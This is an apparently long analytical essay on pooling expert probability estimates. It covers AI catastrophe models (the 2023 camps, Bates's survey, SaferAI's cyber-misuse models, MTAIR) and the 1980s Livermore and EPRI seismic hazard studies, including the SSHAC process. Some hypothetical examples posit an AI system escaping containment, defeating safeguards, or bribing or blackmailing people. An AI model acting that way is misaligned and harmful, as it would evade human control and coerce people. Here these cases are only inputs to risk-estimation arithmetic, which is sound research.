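A modeller can use pooled values at the nodes and still get 10.06% by updating the camps' weights after each step. The concerned camp gave the first step 80% and the skeptics gave it 10%, so with equal weights the pooled value is 45%. If the step happens, the concerned camp predicted it better, and its weight should rise from one half to 8/9. The pooled value for the second step is then 46%, rather than the 31% that equal weights would give. If that step happens too, the concerned camp's weight rises to 97%, and the pooled value for the third step is 49%. Multiplying the three pooled values before rounding gives 10.06%.

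This correction assumes that a camp which is right about one step is probably right about the next. If the three disagreements were unrelated, knowing who is right about the first step would not help predict who is right about the second, and 4.2% would be the correct answer. The correction therefore depends on whether the camps' *errors* are correlated. Correlated answers alone don't show this, because a group could share several opinions for social reasons and be right about some of them and wrong about others.

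There is some reason to expect each 2023 camp's errors to be linked across questions, since the organisers traced much of the disagreement to general starting points. The skeptics expect the world to change slowly, which, if true, would affect both how soon AI surpasses people and how much time society has to respond. It is less clear that slow change would affect how hard it would be to kill every human.

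Another drawback of node averaging is that the answer depends on how many steps the modeller draws. The next table shows the result of splitting each camp's total into a chain of equal steps, averaging across camps at each step and multiplying the averages.

| Steps in the chain | Result of averaging at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.06% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.1% |

As the number of steps increases, the figure falls towards 1.5%, the geometric mean of the two totals. A modeller who has rejected geometric averaging can therefore end up close to it just by dividing the model into many steps. The result of logarithmic pooling also depends on where the modeller pools. In the three-step chain, it is 2.7% if the modeller pools at the nodes and 1.7% at the end.

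The order also changes how much a safeguard appears to be worth. Suppose both camps agree that a new containment method cuts the chance of escape to 10%. The concerned camp's total falls to 4% and the skeptics' to 0.1%, so the average of the outputs drops by 8 percentage points. The node-averaged model's estimate drops by only 2.8 points. A funder who used that model to compare the method's cost with its benefit would count about a third of the benefit found by averaging the outputs.

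### What happened in the "Dissolving AI Risk" survey

Bates's simulation combined the experts' answers at each step of the model, though it wasn't presented that way, because each run mixed answers from different people among the 42 respondents. A reader pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the results could be found without a simulation, since it had to approach the product of the arithmetic averages for the six steps. Bates tried this and got 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation, and attributed the difference to missing survey answers. The figure of about 9.7%, which critics preferred to the headline 1.6%, therefore also came from averaging the experts' answers at each step.

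That figure is too low if respondents who gave low answers at one step also tended to give them at others, which they did to some extent. In a count that Bates posted, the 19 answers below 10% came from ten people, three of whom gave at least three each. If the low answers had been spread at random, one would expect fewer than one person to give that many. Bates accepted this as some evidence of correlation but didn't think it strong enough to overturn the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones.

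The essay focuses more on correlation in the world. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gives the example of AI arriving through human brain emulation, which might also make alignment easy. Random draws from separate sets of answers can't represent that link.

Mixing respondents also lets outliers affect more runs. A person with extremely low answers at three steps lowers the result of about three runs in 42, but would affect only one in 42 if the model kept each person's answers together. When Bates reran the model without the lowest tenth of the estimates, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

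### One expert at a time

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, avoided this mixing in the nine cyberattack models it published in December 2025 (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model covers a different attack and calculates expected yearly damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

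The team asked a panel of human experts to estimate quantities in one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The attackers in the model are at the third of five skill levels, which run from hobbyists to the most capable states. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts were given a task from a standard test and imagined that attackers could use an AI system for which it was the hardest solvable task. They then estimated a quantity, such as the number of attackers. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert faced 50 questions. For each, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those bounds.

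The experts answered alone, discussed their estimates and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered alone again. The team fitted a probability distribution to each final answer. They used a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, for probabilities and a related curve with lower and upper limits for quantities.

For each sample, the computer picks one of the nine experts with equal probability, draws a value for *every* factor in the model from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they do this to capture the correlation in experts' estimates.

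The result is an equal-weight mixture of nine individual branches. Each sample is a run of the model as one expert filled it in, and about a ninth of the samples come from each expert. If R₁ is the average damage in the first expert's version, R₂ in the second's and so on, the overall average is (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₉) ÷ 9. A modeller would get the same number by running nine complete models and averaging their outputs.

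SaferAI didn't sort its experts into camps. If six of the nine had belonged to one camp and three to another, the camps would have had weights of two thirds and one third simply because of who accepted the invitation.

Drawing every factor in a sample from one expert doesn't remove every correlation problem, because the computer still draws the factors independently of each other. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to be very useful or hardly useful to attackers, so that each of two steps would succeed 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. The chance that both steps succeed is 34%, but independent draws give 25% on average. This is the same averaging error, now within one expert's beliefs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, which doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though easier attacks should attract more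 people. They mention two remedies, a shared cause in the model (such as the attacker's skill) and copulas, which are functions that tie distributions together. They left copulas out to keep the first version simple.

### How far the cyber experts and their AI substitutes differed

The experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also widened as the imagined AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that part of the contrast may be arithmetical, because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1.

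They also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were as confident as experts near the average. An equal-weight mixture doesn't reduce the weight of their answers, or of careless ones. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it.

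High estimates strongly influenced the panel's overall result. The average increase in risk was higher than at least three quarters of the samples. A single expert could produce this pattern. If eight experts expected damage to grow by half and the ninth expected it to grow fiftyfold, the equal-weight average would be a nearly sevenfold increase.

Fifty questions is a lot for each expert to answer, so the team also gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each of them. This simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so a panel that is 70% lower on each of two quantities ends up with 9% of the damage, an elevenfold difference. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were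 much larger than the simulated panel's, and could be more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and in earlier tests their answers were close to those of the more conservative of two groups of human experts. SaferAI's other eight risk models use simulated estimates for the effect of AI. If human experts would also split over the attacks in those models, a simulated panel that resembles one side gives the other side almost no weight, and the narrow spread of its answers makes the result look more certain than it is. Newer AI models may answer differently, but a modeller would have to check their answers against those of humans from both sides.

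### When the camps would draw different models

All nine of SaferAI's experts filled in the same diagram. Camps that disagree about AI catastrophe may not accept a common diagram, and then there is nothing to average at some nodes. A separate branch for each camp can handle this, because the branches can have different steps and connections as long as they share an output, such as the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

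One camp may include a step that the other leaves out, as several skeptics did with advances in robotics. A modeller with one shared diagram could add a robotics step and enter 20% for the skeptics, as their forecast about robots, and 100% for the concerned camp, because it doesn't think robots are necessary. The average, 60%, would combine a forecast with a number that means the forecast is irrelevant. Separate branches avoid this because only the skeptics' model includes the step.

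The camps may also disagree about which events depend on each other. Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, and both camps think each one fails 10% of the time. One camp thinks the failures are unrelated, so it estimates that both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. The other thinks a system that can defeat one can always defeat the other, so it estimates 10%. Their results differ by a factor of ten, even though they give the same number for each safeguard. SaferAI's practice of asking for each step's probability *given* success at the previous one helps here, because the camps would then answer 10% and 100% for the second safeguard. Without such a question, a node-by-node model has no disagreement to pool, and whoever drew the diagram has already decided whether the failures are related.

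One camp may also leave out a whole pathway. Suppose the concerned camp sees a 4% risk from AI-controlled robots and a separate 10% risk from an AI system that bribes or blackmails people, for a total of 13.6%. The skeptics consider only robots, at 0.1%. Averaging the two camps' final results gives about 6.9%. Averaging their estimates at each node before running the model gives almost the same result if the modeller enters zero for the skeptics' missing estimate, but 11.8% if the modeller uses the concerned camp's 10% alone. Zero may be too low, since the skeptics may not think a pathway is impossible just because they didn't mention it. Modellers often add a "leak" term, a small probability for causes that nobody listed. SaferAI set its leak terms to zero for simplicity.

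*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to put such disagreements into a single map. The project extended an earlier diagram of the debate's main cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It drew on published arguments and conversations with experts to map the hypotheses and the relationships between them, in software that can take probability estimates. Rival answers to a crux become alternative values of one node, which makes it easy to find where two people disagree. But if a modeller fills in each crux with an average over experts, the camps get mixed at every node, as in the three-step chain. To prevent that, the modeller needs to add a node for "which camp is right", with arrows to all the cruxes on which the camps differ. The map then contains both branches, and the probabilities on the added node are the mixture weights.

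*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, describes how MTAIR's software demonstration combined two views at the output. The "inside view" was the chain of steps that Joe Carlsmith had set out. The "outside view" was a set of starting probabilities, which generally come from how often comparable things have happened. A weighting step turned the two views into one probability of existential catastrophe. Only the final numbers could be averaged, because an outside view may have no chain of steps. This arrangement suits the 2023 camps fairly well, given their different starting points.

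The same chapter describes a successor, AMTAIR, which is meant to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks automatically. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. AMTAIR represents worldviews as different probability distributions over the same set of possible futures. The goal is to compare how likely a catastrophe is under different sets of assumptions, so that people can argue about the assumptions. This keeps the camps separate, but the shared set must include every future that any camp considers possible. Transcribing the arguments can also introduce errors. The chapter's six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument multiply to 6.4%, but it reports a total of 5%.

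A reader of Bates suggested the simpler procedure of writing several models with different structures, asking people how good each one is, running each separately and averaging the results with those ratings as weights. The reader expected that a model with many routes to catastrophe, used in the same kind of survey, would give a far higher risk than Carlsmith's chain, and thought that figure would be just as unreliable. Bates answered that people who believe in many routes should publish a model of their own. Few models were available in 2022. A search of two online forums had found eleven sets of estimates, Carlsmith's and those of ten reviewers who had put their own numbers into the same six steps.

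### What branches cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra labour. SaferAI's panel needed up to a month of part-time work per expert for one model with one structure. If each camp has a different diagram, somebody has to draw and check two models, and members of both camps have to fill them in. A modeller can save effort by asking both camps only about the nodes where they might differ, much as SaferAI skipped the effect of AI on any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without it. But the modeller can't always tell in advance where the camps will differ. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were not strong cruxes.

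A larger worry is that a camp's branch may not match any one expert's views. If a modeller fills in the concerned branch with the median concerned answer at each node, the numbers come from different people, and the averaging error recurs within the camp. The person who said 90% and 10% and the person who said 10% and 90% could easily be in the same camp. Splitting the model into narrower steps makes this worse. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, so the combined estimates might not represent any coherent scenario.

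SaferAI's sampling method is a good way to do this. The modeller can pick a camp according to its weight, then pick one member of that camp and take every number from that member. The camp's branch becomes a mixture of its members' own models, and the results still show how those members differ. Asking each expert for a direct estimate of the total risk is a useful check on the diagram. When Bates did this, the 14 self-described experts put the overall risk at 39.1% on average, while multiplying their average answers to the six steps gave 29.6%. The experts may have been thinking of routes outside the chain, or averaging each step separately may have lost the correlation between their answers.

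Some experts won't belong to either camp, since experts in general are less neatly divided than those recruited for the 2023 study. A modeller who uses only two branches has to assign the people in the middle to one side or leave them out. SaferAI gave each expert a separate branch, which avoids the sorting, but then the number of people recruited from each camp determines its weight. A third branch for intermediate views is a reasonable compromise if enough people hold them.

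The hardest objection to answer is that two separate branches leave out views that combine parts of both camps. The branches give no weight to six of the eight combinations in the three-step chain, and some of those six may be sensible. For example, a person could agree with the concerned camp that AI systems will often develop dangerous goals, and agree with the skeptics that people would stop them in time. On that view the risk is 4%, which neither branch represents.

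Node averaging includes these combinations, but it gives each of them as much weight as each camp's own view, whether or not anybody holds it. A modeller can choose something in between. For example, putting 70% of the weight on one camp being right throughout and 30% on the three disagreements being unrelated produces a risk of 8.3%. It would be better to ask people which combinations they find believable and weight those directly, much as earthquake analysts can do with logic trees, which weight each alternative at each step. Two camps and three steps produce only eight combinations, but ten steps produce 1,024, so the modeller would then have to decide which disagreements belong together and let only those groups vary separately.

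## Why did two studies of the same nuclear sites give different earthquake risks?

Earthquake analysts faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when two large studies estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear power stations in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Damaging earthquakes are so rare there that experts had to supply much of the input. The two studies drew on much the same science, but their average results were far apart for most sites. A large part of the difference came from how each group of analysts had questioned its experts and combined their answers.

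### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

Both studies used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how likely shaking of each strength is at a given site. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) traces the method to a 1968 paper by the engineer C. Allin Cornell and describes its steps. The analyst first maps the earthquake sources around the site. Some are known faults, and others are broad zones in which an earthquake is equally likely to start anywhere.

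For each source, the analyst then estimates how often earthquakes of each size occur. The usual formula is the Gutenberg-Richter relationship:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a reflects how active the source is, and b controls how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. If b is 1, they become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. The analyst also sets a maximum magnitude for the source.

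The calculation next needs a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking at the site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Two earthquakes of the same size and at the same distance can shake a site quite differently, so the model gives a range of accelerations, usually in fractions of g (the acceleration of gravity), with a probability for each. The table shows an invented example for one source and shaking stronger than 0.2g.

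| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Chance that one shakes the site above 0.2g | Yearly rate of such shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0002 |
| About 6 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.0003 |
| About 7 | 0.001 | 20% | 0.0002 |

The last column adds up to 0.0007 a year, or about one chance in 1,400. A real calculation does the same sum over every source, magnitude and distance:

rate of shaking above level x = sum over sources of ν × ∫∫ P(shaking > x | m, r) f(m) f(r | m) dr dm

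In this formula, ν is the source's yearly number of earthquakes large enough to matter, and the two f terms describe how often each magnitude m and distance r occur. Repeating the calculation for 0.1g, 0.3g, 0.4g and so on gives the hazard curve, which shows the yearly probability that shaking at one site exceeds each strength.

### Reading a mean and a median off a logic tree

A single hazard curve allows for chance, such as where the next earthquake will start, but not for the analyst's doubts about the inputs, which are called epistemic uncertainty. To include those doubts, the analyst draws a logic tree, a diagram of the alternative models or values with a weight on each. Suppose a tree has only two branches, one for a ground-motion model with a weight of 0.4 and one for another model with a weight of 0.6, and the analyst calculates a hazard curve with each model. The figures below, also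 invented, are chances in 10,000 per year.

| Shaking stronger than | First model (0.4) | Second model (0.6) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1g | 100 | 10 | 46 | 10 |
| 0.2g | 20 | 1 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 0.4g | 4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The mean is the weighted average, so at 0.2g it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6. To find the median, the analyst lists the branches from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the total reaches one half. The second model's weight of 0.6 is already more than half, so the median curve is that model's curve. An engineer who must design for shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would choose 0.2g from the median curve and a little over 0.4g from the mean curve.

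With so few branches, a small change in the weights can make the median jump. If the second model's weight fell from 0.6 to 0.49, the median at 0.2g would rise from 1 to 20, while the mean would rise only from 8.6 to 10.7. The median for the two AI camps of 2023 could also jump between 0.12% and 20%, because it equals the estimate of whichever camp has more than half the weight.

Real trees branch at many points. A tree with three source maps, two maximum magnitudes and four ground-motion models has 24 paths. Each path has its own hazard curve, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. With this many paths, the median moves more smoothly, and the analyst can read off other percentiles in the same way. If the 85th percentile at 0.2g is a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the analyst is 85% confident that the true chance is lower.

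### How the two studies used their experts

A large earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982, the US Geological Survey wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, to suggest assessing the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rockies. It also recommended that the nuclear industry carry out an independent study, so a consortium of utilities funded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to study 56 of the sites. The main results of both studies appeared in 1989.

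| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake sources and rates | 11 experts, each answering alone | Six teams of earth scientists |
| Ground motion | Five experts, each supplying several models | A few analysts at one consulting company, who chose three models |
| Combination | Every source expert paired with every ground-motion expert | Hazard calculated with each of the three models, then a weighted total |

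Livermore's experts filled in questionnaires about earthquake sources. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the laboratory kept discussion to a minimum because it didn't want to influence the experts' choice of ground-motion models. Pairing the source experts with the ground-motion experts produced 55 combinations, which a Monte Carlo simulation turned into a distribution of hazard. Mixing experts this way is less of a problem than in Bates's AI survey, because the two panels answered different questions and each expert's answers were kept together.

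Each EPRI team had to agree on a joint interpretation, so discussion probably kept some extreme opinions out of the model. For ground motion, EPRI's analysts gathered information in workshops but made the final choice of models and weights themselves, so these inputs could vary less than Livermore's.

### Large gaps in the mean, smaller ones in the median

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the dispute in the 1990s. Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher than EPRI's, by orders of magnitude in the original results. The medians were closer together, but Livermore's was still well above EPRI's at two of three widely separated sites that the panel plotted. Livermore's range from the 15th to the 85th percentile was also much wider. Both studies still ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order.

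The wide range partly explains why the means were much further apart than the medians. The largest estimates dominated the average, as they did in the linear pool of the two AI camps.

A single expert can have this effect. Suppose four ground-motion experts' models each imply that severe shaking has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and a fifth expert's model implies 1 in 1,000. The equal-weight mean is about 1 in 4,800, which is about 21 times the other four experts' figure, and the fifth expert's figure accounts for 96% of it. The median stays at 1 in 100,000. If the fifth expert's figure had been a hundred times lower than the others', the mean would have fallen by only about a fifth.

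Livermore had just five ground-motion experts, so one extreme view could distort its mean. Budnitz and colleagues write that one expert's indefensibly high probability had outweighed everyone else's in some earlier studies, though they don't name the studies. *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a shorter article by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. That example concerns the earthquakes themselves, but an extreme ground-motion model can distort a mean just as badly.

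### Why the inputs differed

In 1987, Livermore compared the two studies' interim results and found three technical reasons for the gap. First, the studies used different minimum magnitudes for the earthquakes they counted. For example, if the first table above also included one magnitude 4 earthquake a year, with a 0.02% chance of shaking the site above 0.2g, the total rate would rise from 7 to 9 in 10,000. Second, the studies used different ground-motion models. Third, only Livermore corrected for local conditions at each site, such as soft soil that can amplify shaking.

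The National Research Council panel accepted that these differences explained why the results diverged. It was less satisfied that they explained why competent analysts with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Livermore later found that one cause was the way it had asked its questions.

For each source, the 1980s questionnaires asked for a and b in the Gutenberg-Richter formula and then for the uncertainty in each, although the two numbers are usually correlated. Suppose an expert's best values are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. The expert also thinks a could be off by 0.5 in either direction, and b by 0.2.

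| a | b | Magnitude 4 or more, per year | Magnitude 7 or more, per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 79 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the average rate of large earthquakes is 22 per 10,000 years, or 22 times the expert's best estimate. Nearly all of that comes from the first row, which also implies two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year. At that rate, instruments would have recorded about 70 in 35 years, while the expert's best values predict three or four. The expert would surely have rejected that combination if anyone had shown it to them. Keeping only the two middle rows, which fit the record much better, lowers the average to 4 per 10,000 years.

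An AI risk model makes the same error when it draws one expert's correlated estimates independently.

### What changed when Livermore asked again

Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993, and the Commission published the results in 1994 in Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (NUREG-1488). The laboratory replaced the questionnaires on earthquake rates with individual interviews. Before the interviews, the experts received curves showing the earthquakes on record and the rates that their own earlier answers implied. The interviewers then asked for the yearly number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, with an upper and a lower bound for each, instead of asking for a and b. The first magnitude was 3.75, and the second was three quarters of the way from 3.75 to the source's maximum magnitude. Staff then checked the answers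 against historical records.

Every expert's uncertainty about earthquake rates fell significantly, but their preferred values hardly changed. Even so, Sobel reports that the new answers about earthquakes cut the mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of about five.

The mathematics of skewed distributions shows how this can happen. If uncertainty about a rate follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then:

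mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm. When the 85th percentile is eight times the median, the mean is about 7.5 times the median. If better questions bring the 85th percentile down to three times the median, the mean drops to about 1.8 times the median, even if the median stays the same.

For ground motion, Livermore held a workshop on recent research in August 1992 and then interviewed each expert. It asked them to estimate the shaking from particular earthquakes, such as one of magnitude 5 at a distance of 10 km, and combined their answers into one model. The new ground-motion inputs reduced the mean by a factor of one to ten, depending on the site. If the five experts had contributed equally to the old mean, removing one expert's contribution would have cut it by only a fifth. A tenfold drop therefore means that either several experts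 lowered their estimates or one of them had dominated the old mean, but Sobel's sensitivity tests don't show which.

In those tests, the composite model gave the same hazard as running the experts' models separately, as expected when the analyst combines them at only one node.

Together, the changes reduced Livermore's mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 at 0.2g. Sobel plots Livermore's old and new curves alongside EPRI's for two plants, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Shearon Harris in North Carolina. At both, the revision brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's. Sobel's separate plots for Pilgrim and for Seabrook in New Hampshire show that Livermore's medians also fell.

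The choice between mean and median still matters in the revised results. The next table gives Sobel's figures for a peak acceleration of 250 cm/s² (about a quarter of g), as chances in a million per year.

| Site | Mean | Median | 85th percentile | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 8.2 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | 79 | 36 | 142 | 2.2 |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 59 | 13.5 | 85 | 4.4 |
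| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | 108 | 17 | 121 | 6.2 |
| Clinton, Illinois | 94 | 11.5 | 129 | 8.2 |

The mean and the median can also rank sites differently. By the mean, Fort Calhoun has a higher hazard than Bellefonte, but by the median, Bellefonte's hazard is about twice Fort Calhoun's. For very strong shaking, the mean can be higher than most of the distribution. At 650 cm/s², Fort Calhoun's mean is 18.7 in a million, above its 85th percentile of 17.0. Under the model, there is therefore at least an 85% chance that the mean is too high, although it is still the right average.

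### Was the difference procedural or technical?

In early 1993, the Commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, a group of seven specialists who produced the 1997 report by Budnitz and colleagues. Some sponsors and participants wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it chose to develop a better method for future studies. According to the report's abstract, the most important conclusion is that results differ for procedural rather than technical reasons.

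The main text is more cautious. It reports a strong feeling among analysts that procedure was an important cause, but also that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged and that the committee did not search the old studies for specific errors. The 1998 article says only that procedure is commonly the reason. The conclusion therefore rests on experienced judgment, and nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributed to the gap.

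The best evidence for the verdict is Livermore's second round of questions about earthquake rates. The laboratory questioned its own experts again and kept their source maps. The experts' preferred values barely changed, but the mean fell about fivefold. The ground-motion results are harder to interpret because the experts had new research to consider as well as new questions. This is a substantial gap in the evidence because the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission named ground-motion modelling as the main source of uncertainty in its summary of the 1989 Livermore study.

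Reviewers also disagreed about how much of the gap remained. The National Research Council panel said the means now differed only by small factors, which it considered satisfactory given the uncertainties. A later report, *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update and the 1998-TIP studies*, says the revised Livermore results still differed substantially from EPRI's. Sobel found the largest remaining differences at sites with few earthquakes and at sites on soil. The differences at soil sites suggest that a technical disagreement remained, since Livermore's 1987 comparison had already identified how the studies treated local ground conditions as a cause.

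Procedure seems to have caused much, but probably not all, of the original gap between the two studies' means, at least on Livermore's side. The case is therefore a limited parallel to AI risk. Livermore's experts had answered separately, and some of their uncertainty came from a badly framed question, whereas the AI camps of 2023 still disagreed after two months of argument.

### How the regulator managed with two answers

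The Commission could wait to decide which study was right. Both studies covered sites with existing plants, each designed to shut down safely after shaking of a specified strength, called its safe-shutdown earthquake. The Commission's staff planned to use the revised Livermore figures in safety evaluations, reviews of each plant's weaknesses and early reviews of new sites.

Regulatory Guide 1.165, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1997 for future plants, relied on *median* hazard. The Commission looked at 29 existing sites in the central and eastern states, considered the yearly chance of shaking stronger than each plant's safe-shutdown earthquake, and chose a reference probability of 1 in 100,000. New plants had to be designed to withstand the shaking that the median curve gave for that probability.

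The median was more useful than the mean to a regulator with two conflicting studies, because the medians differed less and one extreme expert could hardly move them. The U.S. Department of Energy (1992) also used medians for its own nuclear facilities. Its standard recommended adjusting the median by a factor of 1.2 for sites with results from only one of the two studies. That adjustment would have been too small to account for the original difference between the means.

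Basing the standard on existing plants also made the choice of study less important. If one study put the hazard three times too high at every site, the reference probability would also be three times too high, and the design shaking for a new plant would stay about the same. This works only if the analyst uses the same study for the standard and the new site, and if the studies agree about which sites are more hazardous, as these two roughly did.

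The method's weakness became clear when the science changed. By 2004, preliminary results from the US Geological Survey had raised the reference probability for the 29 sites to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. If the Commission kept the old figure, new plants would have to withstand much rarer shaking than existing ones. Raising it would hold new plants to the same standard as existing ones, but would also mean accepting a higher estimated risk.

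Regulatory Guide 1.208, which followed in 2007, uses *mean* hazard. It draws on an engineering standard that sets a target for the plant itself: an earthquake should have no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing unacceptable damage to its structures. For the most critical facilities, engineers start from shaking with a mean yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and the design's safety margins must supply the remaining factor of ten. The mean suits this kind of target because every branch of the logic tree, including the dangerous ones, contributes to it in proportion to its weight. A median can be unaffected by a branch with 40% of the weight, as in the two-branch example.

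Returning to the mean restored the influence of extreme estimates, so how analysts obtained and weighted those estimates mattered more. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends in the same guide that new hazard models follow the committee's structured procedure for using experts. The Commission later replaced the earthquake source models from both 1980s studies with a single model built using that procedure.

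## What did nuclear analysts adopt in place of averaging their experts?

Nuclear analysts kept averaging. A modern earthquake study still ends with a logic tree and a weighted mean. After 1997, however, they began requiring experts to assess all the serious models in their field, including their rivals', and requiring a named person or team to build and defend the final distribution.

Analysts call this the SSHAC process, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which set out the rules in the 1997 report by Budnitz and colleagues. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later published *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), which drew on 15 years of experience with the two most demanding kinds of study. Its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) added requirements for simpler studies. Studies that followed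 the older guidance remain valid, but new ones should use the 2018 version.

### From each expert's opinion to the state of the field

In their 1998 article, Budnitz and colleagues say earlier studies confused the experts' roles. The same person might both promote a favourite model and judge the whole field. The SSHAC process separates these jobs. A proponent argues for one model, while an evaluator considers all of them and says how credible each one is.

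The two invented ground-motion models from the earlier logic tree can illustrate the change. They put the yearly chance of shaking above 0.2g at 20 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. Suppose three experts divide their confidence between these models, first as proponents and then as evaluators. The hazard figures are again chances in 10,000 per year.

| | Weight on first model, as proponent | Hazard | Weight on first model, as evaluator | Hazard |
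|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100% | 20 | 60% | 12.4 |
| Expert B | 0% | 1 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert C | 0% | 1 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Average | 33% | 7.3 | 40% | 8.6 |

The two averages are close, but the experts' individual results differ by a factor of 20 when they act as proponents and by less than 2 when they act as evaluators. The logic tree still contains both models, which disagree as much as before. But each evaluator's assessment includes that disagreement, so the average depends less on which experts take part. If expert A dropped out, the average would fall from 7.3 to 1 with proponents, but only from 8.6 to 6.7 with evaluators.

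This benefit depends on experts giving real weight to models they dislike. An expert who puts 99% of the weight on one model without a good reason is still acting as a proponent, regardless of their assigned role.

The committee also asked evaluators to look beyond their own opinions. In their 1997 report, Budnitz and colleagues wrote that the goal is to represent "the center, the body, and the range of technical interpretations" that specialists as a whole would hold if they carried out the study themselves. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its outer limits.

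The report calls these specialists "the larger informed technical community". "Informed" is partly hypothetical, because it assumes they have seen the same data and had the same discussions as the evaluators. Budnitz and colleagues compare the integrator, who produces the final distribution, to a pollster, but one who has to estimate what people *would* say after studying evidence that many of them haven't seen.

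The 2012 guidance still has a section whose heading refers to the informed technical community. The NRC's 2018 version drops this imagined community and gives the goal as "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Suppose 80 of 100 specialists use an old ground-motion model out of habit, but a rival model fits new recordings better. A headcount would give the old model a weight of 80%. Under the 1997 wording, it would probably get less, but the integrator would have to guess how the 80 specialists would react to the recordings. Under the 2018 wording, the integrator can compare the models with the recordings directly. That comparison is easier to argue about, but the result depends more on the integrator's own view of what is defensible.

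### Choosing how much effort to spend

Budnitz and colleagues describe four levels of study and illustrate the first three with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. Its engineers want to know whether it would survive the shaking expected about once in 500 years. A geologist who has studied traces of ancient earthquakes in the Wabash Valley believes large ones strike the region every 250 to 500 years on average. If that is right, the bridge is in much more danger than the short written record suggests.

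- **Level 1.** The integrator reads the published research, including earlier hazard studies, and weights the competing models.
- **Level 2.** The integrator also contacts the researchers. In this case, that means asking the geologist why the traces point to large earthquakes and how precisely anyone can date them.
- **Level 3.** The integrator brings the researchers together to present their data and challenge each other's interpretations.
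- **Level 4.** A panel of evaluators hears the same kind of debate, but each evaluator produces a separate assessment. A facilitator leads the discussions and combines the results.

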